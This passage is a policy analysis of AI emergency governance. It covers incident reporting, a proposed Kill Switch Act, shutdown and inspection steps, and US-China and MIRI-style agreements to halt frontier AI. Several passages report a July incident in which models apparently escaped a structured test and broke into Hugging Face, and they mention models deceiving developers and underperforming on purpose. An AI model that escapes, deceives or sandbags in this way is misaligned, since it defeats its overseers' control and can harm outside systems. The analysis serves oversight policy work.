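Covino, Mittelsteadt and O’Brien (2026), in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, say that no federal rule requires companies to report incidents involving their internal models. California, New York and Illinois do require reports of "critical safety incidents", which all three define in the same way. The definition covers four kinds of incident, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026) in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the developer wasn't running a test designed to produce that behavior and the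 incident shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

It's doubtful that the July incident qualifies. The models may have been using every available means to finish a task, without trying to deceive anyone, and it's hard to show that a break-in with limited damage raised the risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena point out that officials need a report to find out whether the risk has gone up, so reporting shouldn't depend on showing that it has. They would require reports of unexpected behavior, signs of dangerous ability and security failures, even when nobody has been hurt.

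Representative Nathaniel Moran, Lieu's partner on the Kill Switch Act, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in June, before the OpenAI incident. The bill would require developers to disclose safety incidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte have proposed a broader bill, the FRONTIER AI Act, which also deals with reporting.

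The Kill Switch Act might not have covered the July incident either. Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to both the June withdrawals and the July incident (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). But the bill only covers incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the July incident began in a structured test. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the models escaped. It is also unclear whether the bill covers the June case, because it mainly concerns models that act against their developers' intentions, while officials were worried about what users might do with the models. A short amendment could fix the testing problem by covering any test whose effects reach an outside system.

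### An emergency plan in six steps

Barnett and Scher ask what emergency plans governments and AI companies should have. Each plan has to cover everything from the first sign of trouble to the investigation afterward.

| Step | What exists now | Missing link |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Company monitoring, voluntary tests before release | An outside view of models in internal use |
| Report | State laws with high thresholds | A federal duty to report, and an office that always answers |
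| Decide | Export letters from Commerce | Agreed triggers and a named decision-maker |
| Shut down | Each company's own controls | A duty to keep them working, and power over training |
| Confirm | The company's word | Inspectors who can enter and know what to check |
| Learn | Voluntary summaries | An independent investigation |

**Detect.** Covino and colleagues say OpenAI found evidence of the July escape nine or ten days after it happened. They suggest extending the voluntary testing framework to models that companies have started using internally. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) go further, proposing government auditors stationed inside AI companies, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, and regular interviews with employees.

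The Kill Switch Act would give a company 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. Under that deadline, the report in the July case could have arrived more than three weeks after the escape. Nuclear plants must notify their regulator within an hour of declaring an emergency. For urgent AI cases, Arnold and Llerena sensibly propose that the company send a brief notice at once and the details after it has dealt with the problem. Worried employees may also make reports. In a scenario by Wasil and colleagues, staff at a leading company see the danger coming but don't know whom to call, so the paper proposes a hotline staffed by people trained to recognize an AI emergency.

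**Decide.** The chain of command is the weakest part. The director of the NSA decides which models the testing framework covers, Commerce controls exports and houses CAISI's testers, and the Kill Switch Act would give the shutdown power to Homeland Security. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee that the June letter hadn't gone through a review by other agencies and didn't need one. Skipping that review makes a decision faster, but it means nobody had to ask the NSA whether the danger was real or the Department of Energy whether a power company relied on the model. A presidential directive could name the official who decides, a deputy for when that official is unreachable, and the agencies to consult within the first hour. It could also list triggers in advance, such as a model copying its own weights to an outside server.

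**Shut down.** The available controls can be crude. The order Anthropic received in June concerned foreigners, but the company could obey it quickly only by cutting off everyone. A company that can stop one model, one customer or one kind of task would cause less disruption. The Kill Switch Act asks officials to consider these more limited measures, including moving essential services to an earlier version of the model. Hospitals and utilities would have to test that move beforehand.

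**Confirm.** Anyone with an account can see that a public model has gone offline, but the company could still be running it internally without outsiders knowing. The Kill Switch Act provides for audits and on-site inspections by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that helps defend computer networks. Its inspectors would probably need help from CAISI and the national laboratories, which know more about large AI clusters. The bill also requires the company to preserve the model's weights. Both investigators and thieves will want them, which is another reason to have a highly secure cluster ready.

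**Learn.** State laws require incident reports to include little more than a date and a short summary. To judge the July incident, Arnold and Llerena would want to know how strong the test environment was, what instructions the models had and how long the company took to regain control. The National Transportation Safety Board is a good precedent because it investigates plane crashes independently and publishes its findings. A similar board for AI could keep dangerous details secret and still tell other developers which safeguard had failed.

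In 2024, CISA ran two tabletop exercises with companies on AI security incidents, and in January 2025 it published a playbook for sharing information about such incidents. The exercises and the playbook depend on voluntary cooperation and mainly concern attacks on AI systems, so they don't cover an order to shut one down. Wasil and colleagues reported in 2024 that the government's National Preparedness Report didn't mention AI risks.

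A better exercise would start with an unannounced call to a company at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. Officials would have to decide from incomplete evidence, the company would shut down a test model, and inspectors would confirm the shutdown, while someone timed every step. Repeating the exercise at each leading company would show how long it takes to carry out a halt.

### False alarms and abuse

Some shutdown orders will turn out to be mistakes, and customers will lose service needlessly. Suppose officials issue ten orders and nine are false alarms. If each order keeps a model offline for 19 days, as happened to Fable 5, customers lose 171 days of service to false alarms. If each order expires after three days unless officials present new evidence, customers lose 27 days. But three days may be too little time to understand a failure like the one in July, so officials would have to renew the order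 in serious cases.

Deliberate abuse is harder to prevent. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* notes that the Trump administration would decide when to use the new power. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court when Commerce sent its June letter. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the action arbitrary because it rested on no formal test or agreed threshold, and said it was hard to tell whether the motive was safety or hostility to the company. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election, or blocks a company while approving a competitor in which his family has invested.

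Secrecy makes such abuse easier. The administration hasn't published the rules of its testing framework, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy is suing to get information about them (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Even if the test questions stay secret, the standard should be public, because a company can't show that it was treated unfairly without knowing it.

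The Kill Switch Act includes some safeguards. The Secretary must report each order to Congress, and the company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The order stays in force while the Secretary reconsiders, which is right for a real emergency. But the bill doesn't make orders expire, and the company's request is automatically denied if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days. Frazier (2026) objects in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers still haven't made clear who would decide, what would be shut down and when that would be justified.

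Requiring more people to agree reduces the risk of abuse but slows the response. American surveillance law handles a similar problem by letting the Attorney General approve emergency wiretaps immediately, as long as the government applies to a court within seven days. An AI law could let one official order a halt of up to three days. A longer halt would need a written technical finding from CAISI, the agreement of a second department and a judge's approval. Congress could vote to end it at any time. The same test would have to apply to every model of similar ability, so a president who wanted to punish one company would have to halt its competitors' comparable models as well.

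## Negotiating an agreement with China and other states

The United States and China have agreed to discuss the risks of advanced AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. So far, they have announced no limits on what either country may build.

### What the two governments have agreed

The current US-China talks on AI grew out of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials discussed AI at a round of trade talks in September, and that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. Diplomats had held a separate meeting on AI in Geneva in 2024. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that by the end of Xi Jinping's subsequent state visit to Washington, the two sides had agreed to hold another round in November and set up a communication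 channel for AI-related incidents.

On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States wanted to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command.

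Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, and accounts of what they agreed about AI differ. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks, but the only new agreement it records is to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. Xinhua's longer Chinese-language account adds that Trump named "super intelligence", along with farm products and energy, as an area for more cooperation. Neither account mentions the incident channel.

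Trump told reporters on November 20 that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik. But a day earlier he had told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would go further than the 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how the commitment to human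 involvement will work.

It isn't clear whether the next round of the dialogue took place in November. A caption in a November 24 commentary by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese outlet Caixin still described it as due that month. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Who staffs the incident channel and what triggers an alert

Neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel, which incidents call for an alert, or how the other side should respond to one, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a reposted Chinese commentary, says Bessent leads for the United States and China has not named anyone to run its end. It also describes an unresolved dispute over who decides what counts as a serious national security threat.

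The commentary uses one incident to show why the trigger is hard to define. CNN reported in September that an American military analyst had used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and that the resulting report wrongly said the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Special forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst found the mistake. The Pentagon declined to comment. The incident could have led to a clash between the United States and China, but a channel for runaway AI wouldn't have covered it because no model had escaped or attacked anything.

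A useful trigger therefore has to cover military errors that affect the other side's forces, as well as AI escapes and AI-run attacks on its networks. It also has to apply before anyone knows the cause. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until a Swedish power plant had detected the radiation. That September, governments adopted a convention requiring prompt notice of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. An AI accident might leave no trace that other countries could detect, so the country where it happened could more easily stay silent.

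Even a well-designed channel fails if nobody answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Washington and Moscow test their own hotline every hour. The United States and China could do something similar, then rehearse with an invented incident to measure how long a warning takes to reach someone who can act on it. Christopher LaRoche warns, in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarized by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

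### What China says it wants

Xi's standard phrase is that AI must always remain under human control. In September he also proposed preventing the misuse and abuse of AI together, according to Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*. The fullest list of aims comes from Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by a Chinese state-media account that had spoken to people involved in the negotiations. It suggests that the two sides:

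- agree on how to classify AI risks, including what counts as a severe loss of control
- settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a side that doesn't report
- give China a full part in discussions of AI and let more countries be heard

The second item is more demanding than anything the White House has published, since it includes consequences for staying silent.

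*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, a November 2026 essay in the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, went further. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay makes it harder to argue that Chinese officials see the subject as science fiction. It is weaker evidence that they would accept a halt, because a government can fear losing control of AI and still conclude that it should build the technology first.

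"Human control" is also ambiguous. To a Chinese official, it may include the Party's control over what a model tells citizens, which no American negotiator could promise to help with. Intelligence agencies could investigate which Chinese officials worry about AI systems escaping and committing sabotage, and whether those officials have any influence over Xi.

Export controls are another obstacle. Huxiu's commentary says the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, kept chip controls off the September agenda. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the controls, including for Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. China will probably ask the US to loosen them in return for any limit on its own AI, but the extra chips would let it move faster if it later violated the agreement.

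### The terms of MIRI's agreement

MIRI's team would start with the United States and China because they lead in AI and could pressure other countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* makes them the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. The Council can admit other powerful states, but it is kept small so that members can change the rules quickly. A technical body carries out inspections and analysis. The United States and China also keep their own means of checking on each other, because neither would rely on an international staff alone.

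Each member would have to:

- enforce the limits on training and research through its own laws
- find the AI chips on its territory and move all but small clusters into monitored buildings
- help track new chips from the factory onward
- give inspectors continuing access to monitored chips, and accept short-notice inspections of suspected sites
- protect whistleblowers

The coalition would grow in stages, and other countries would get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Reluctant countries could face sanctions.

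An earlier version of the plan is a treaty text that MIRI published in 2025 to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Under that text, members would normally begin enforcement with measures such as sanctions, asset freezes and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, a member could take "protective actions", ranging from cyber sabotage to military strikes, against any country close to building superintelligence, including one that never joined the treaty.

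The same text lets a member leave after a year's notice, but during that year it must give up or disable its large chip clusters and show that it will be unable to build dangerous AI afterward. A country that wanted to leave to build such AI would refuse, so the others would have to treat withdrawal much like a violation. These conditions close a loophole, but they also make signing a bigger commitment than joining most arms treaties, which let members leave with their weapons.

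MIRI's team admits that the agreement would give up the American lead, but considers this better than a race, which it thinks carries at least a 10% chance of human extinction.

### Narrower agreements

| Agreement | What each side promises | What the other has to check | What could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notice | To warn of serious accidents | Very little in advance | All AI development |
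| Shared testing methods | To exchange and compare safety tests | Whether both get similar scores on the same model | All AI development |
| Non-proliferation | To keep dangerous models and large chip clusters from other states and terrorists | Exports, open releases, protection of weights | Both countries' own development |
| Limits on automated research | To stay below an agreed threshold | Work inside data centers and companies | Other AI development |
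| MIRI's halt | To stop large training runs and named research | Chips, workloads and researchers | Use of existing models, narrow systems |

Governments could start notifying each other of AI incidents and doing shared testing now, because a broken promise would do the other side little harm. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes. During the Cold War, in 1962, a Pentagon official publicly described the electronic locks on American nuclear weapons, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to install its own. Sharing a method for detecting when a model underperforms on purpose would be similar. Sharing a test of whether a model can design a pathogen would be riskier, since the questions themselves might help a weapons program.

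Non-proliferation would serve the US and Chinese governments' shared interest in keeping dangerous technology away from everyone else. Washington and Moscow negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 while building thousands of warheads. But a ban on releasing the weights of dangerous AI models would disadvantage China more, at least at first, and it wouldn't stop either government from losing control of its own systems.

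Limits on automated research come closest to addressing that danger without stopping all AI development. They are also the hardest of the narrower options to verify, so they may have to wait for better technology.

### Four arms-control precedents

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties (START) show that rivals can let each other's inspectors into highly secret sites. Under New START, which took effect in 2011, the United States and Russia each allowed up to 18 inspections a year, and the two countries exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their weapons. Every missile had a unique identifying number, so inspectors could check it against what its owner had declared. A register of AI chips could let inspectors check chips in the same way.

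But under New START, each side had at most 700 deployed missiles and bombers to count, all owned by the state, whereas companies have bought millions of AI chips. A chip can also switch from legal to illegal work in minutes, while a missile has only one purpose. It also helped that the two sides' arsenals were roughly equal. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that China refuses to join nuclear reduction talks because its arsenal is much smaller. China could make the same argument about its stock of chips. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

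Members of the Open Skies Treaty made more than 1,500 observation flights after it took effect in 2002. The host country could examine the aircraft and put its own officers on board. All members could obtain the pictures, so a government could use them to make an accusation without exposing a spy. Negotiators could copy this approach for power meters in data centers, with both sides examining the device and receiving the same readings.

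Aerial photographs wouldn't show what a data center's chips are doing. The Open Skies Treaty also gave the United States little that its satellites didn't already provide, so the United States had less to lose by leaving. It withdrew in 2020, complaining among other things about Russian restrictions on flights over Kaliningrad, and Russia followed in 2021.

**The Biological Weapons Convention.** The Soviet Union's secret germ weapons program showed the danger of a ban without inspections. Negotiators later spent six years trying to add verification. In 2001 the United States rejected their draft, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheaters and would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefense laboratories. American AI companies would make similar objections. Negotiators should settle inspections before signing a ban, because members have little reason to accept them afterward.

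The comparison is too pessimistic for large training runs, which are harder to hide than a germ laboratory. It fits small-scale AI research much better, because its purpose may be visible only in the researchers' notes.

In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits that lengthened its breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough fuel for a bomb, from two or three months to about a year. It shipped about 11 tons of enriched uranium to Russia and allowed continuous monitoring of its main nuclear sites. If Iran broke the deal, any of the other participants could trigger the return of UN sanctions, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto this. Setting a target breakout time is a good idea for AI too, because negotiators can use it to work out how many chips and how much delay they can tolerate.

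The deal allowed up to 24 days for settling disputes over access to a suspicious site. By the earlier estimate, a hidden cluster of 10,000 AI chips could complete eight training runs at MIRI's limit in that time. A country also can't ship its knowledge abroad as it can uranium. The larger difference is political, because six powers pressed a much weaker country to accept limits they didn't accept themselves, and nobody could do that to China or the United States.

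### Who stops first

MIRI's team estimates that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. New START took nearly a year to negotiate. If the US paused during talks of similar length, it would therefore lose its whole lead before China had promised anything.

Nuclear testing offers three examples of how a rival might respond to a pause. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated a ban, with no agreed verification. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and within two months it had exploded the largest bomb ever tested. In June 1963 President Kennedy promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as others didn't, and the three countries signed a partial ban eight weeks later. This was the only case of the three in which going first helped, and Kennedy and Khrushchev both already wanted a deal.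 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests for 18 months from August 1985, but President Reagan never joined him.

The United States could pause its largest training runs for 30 days and offer to renew the pause each month if China paused its own and admitted inspectors to a few named sites. If China refused, the United States would have lost at most a month. China's reply would also be useful intelligence, since it would show how seriously its leaders take their own warnings.

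If both countries stop together, they have to agree on where to stop. China would object to freezing both at their present level, because that would preserve the American lead. Many Americans would object to a single low limit on new training, as in MIRI's draft, because it would gradually erase that lead. One compromise would be to let the country that is behind train up to the leader's level under inspection, but this would create additional dangerous models.

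### How much verification is enough

During the Cold War, American officials settled on a practical standard for verification. Paul Nitze, who negotiated for President Reagan, said verification was effective if it would reveal a militarily significant violation in time for the United States to respond and deny the other side the benefit. Verification could meet this standard even if it missed small violations.

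Whether a government should sign an AI agreement also depends on what it fears. Suppose an open race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. Suppose also that under an agreement there is a 30% chance that someone runs a hidden project undetected, and that such a project has the same 10% chance of causing catastrophe. The agreement lowers the overall risk to 3%, so a government worried about losing control of AI should sign.

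Someone who mainly fears a Chinese victory could refuse to sign because of the same 30%. If the United States has an 80% chance of winning an open race, it has a 20% chance of losing. Signing would raise that to 30% if every undetected project were Chinese and succeeded. Better detection would eventually satisfy both people, but the one who fears a Chinese victory needs much more of it. Intelligence agencies could give negotiators an estimate of the undetected share for each size of project, and the president would then have to decide which danger matters more.

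### Bringing in other countries

A deal between the two leaders would gain time, but MIRI's team expects that without global enforcement the next developer would catch up, probably within a couple of years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been fairly successful even though India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and North Korea left. There could be fewer exceptions to a halt, because a single country with superintelligence could defeat its purpose.

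The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, may be a better model. Its members restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, and every UN member eventually joined. AI chips suit this approach because so few companies make them. But a country that wants superintelligence has no harmless substitute, whereas refrigerator makers could switch to other chemicals. Members of an AI agreement would have to offer enough chips for hospitals, universities and businesses to make joining worthwhile, then inspect how the recipients used them.

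Taiwan's factories make most of the world's advanced chips, so no tracking system could work without its government's cooperation, but China rejects any arrangement that treats Taiwan as a state. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects Taiwan's nuclear plants under a special arrangement involving the United States, and a similar arrangement might work for chips.

Smaller countries may also resent rules written by two powers. Responding to the Shenzhen summit's declaration, which criticized international courts, Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute told Reuters that "the big powers dictate, the small powers suffer." Giving seats on MIRI's Council to the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, whose companies the chip supply chain depends on, would address some of this resentment but would also slow the Council's decisions.

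### Answering violations

The UN Security Council couldn't punish the United States or China, the two countries that matter most, because each has a veto. In practice, the main penalty for cheating would be that the other side resumed its own AI development. This is a poor threat for a government that believes the race could kill everyone, and a rival might doubt that the government would follow through.

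Threats of smaller penalties would be easier to believe. If a country kept inspectors out of a site, the others could stop its chip deliveries that day and restore them once it let the inspectors in. A late report might bring extra inspections. The response to a large hidden cluster would have to be much stronger and faster, and agreeing on it beforehand would leave less room for argument.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty shows what happens without such a plan. The United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile in 2014, Russia denied it, and the two sides argued until the United States left the treaty in 2019. By then Russia had deployed the missile. State Department lawyers and intelligence officers who worked on that dispute could say which evidence they were able to share, how long each step took, and whether an earlier penalty might have changed Russia's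 behavior.

### Lasting beyond one government

President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, even though inspectors had repeatedly found Iran in compliance. President Obama had never submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty, which would have required a two-thirds vote. Ratification would make an AI agreement only slightly harder to reverse, because presidents have also withdrawn from ratified treaties without asking Congress.

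Even a small risk of withdrawal adds up over decades. If each new presidential term brought a 15% chance that the United States would leave the agreement, it would have about a 73% chance of leaving within eight terms, or 32 years. China has had one leader since 2012, but his successor could also change course.

Congress can make it harder for a president to withdraw from an AI agreement. In December 2023 it barred presidents from leaving NATO without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or a new law. It could attach a similar condition to an AI agreement, although a president might challenge it in court. Physical measures may last longer than legal ones. A government that had moved its chips into jointly monitored buildings would need time to take them back, and the other side would see this. Companies that had built profitable businesses on permitted AI would also have a reason to defend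 the agreement.

### Whether an agreement is possible or wise

Skeptics can point to the past month, in which Trump has rejected global rules and Bessent has called the American technological lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts think new chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and politics in Washington could strain even the present truce. The two governments also can't agree on what they said in Shenzhen, so they seem unlikely to open their data centers to each other.

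China would also have an advantage in secrecy, because a secret American project would probably leak and a Chinese one might not. China could sign the agreement, slow the United States, obtain more chips as part of the deal and continue in secret. The agreement would delay new medicines, and a two-member Council with power over the world's computing could be used to suppress competitors or critics. For these last two reasons, someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely should reject MIRI's agreement even if China could be trusted.

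Supporters reasonably argue that a deal is possible because political will can change quickly after a scare. The Cuban missile crisis ended in October 1962. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline the following June and signed the partial test ban treaty in August. They were no friendlier than the United States and China are now. China also has a selfish reason to accept a halt, because it is behind and a rival might otherwise get superintelligence first.

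The reply on secret cheating is weaker because it depends on detection rates that nobody outside the intelligence agencies can estimate, and even those agencies may not know them. An agreement could require inspections to succeed at the largest sites before the United States gave up anything it couldn't quickly recover. This would reduce the harm from being deceived but make the early stages less useful against a fast-moving danger.

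The danger of abuse is a reason to write narrow powers and expiry dates into the agreement. Those safeguards conflict with MIRI's wish for a halt until alignment is solved. A five-year agreement that members had to renew would protect less well against a race, but more governments might sign it, and they would have to examine at each renewal whether the danger from AI still justified the restrictions.
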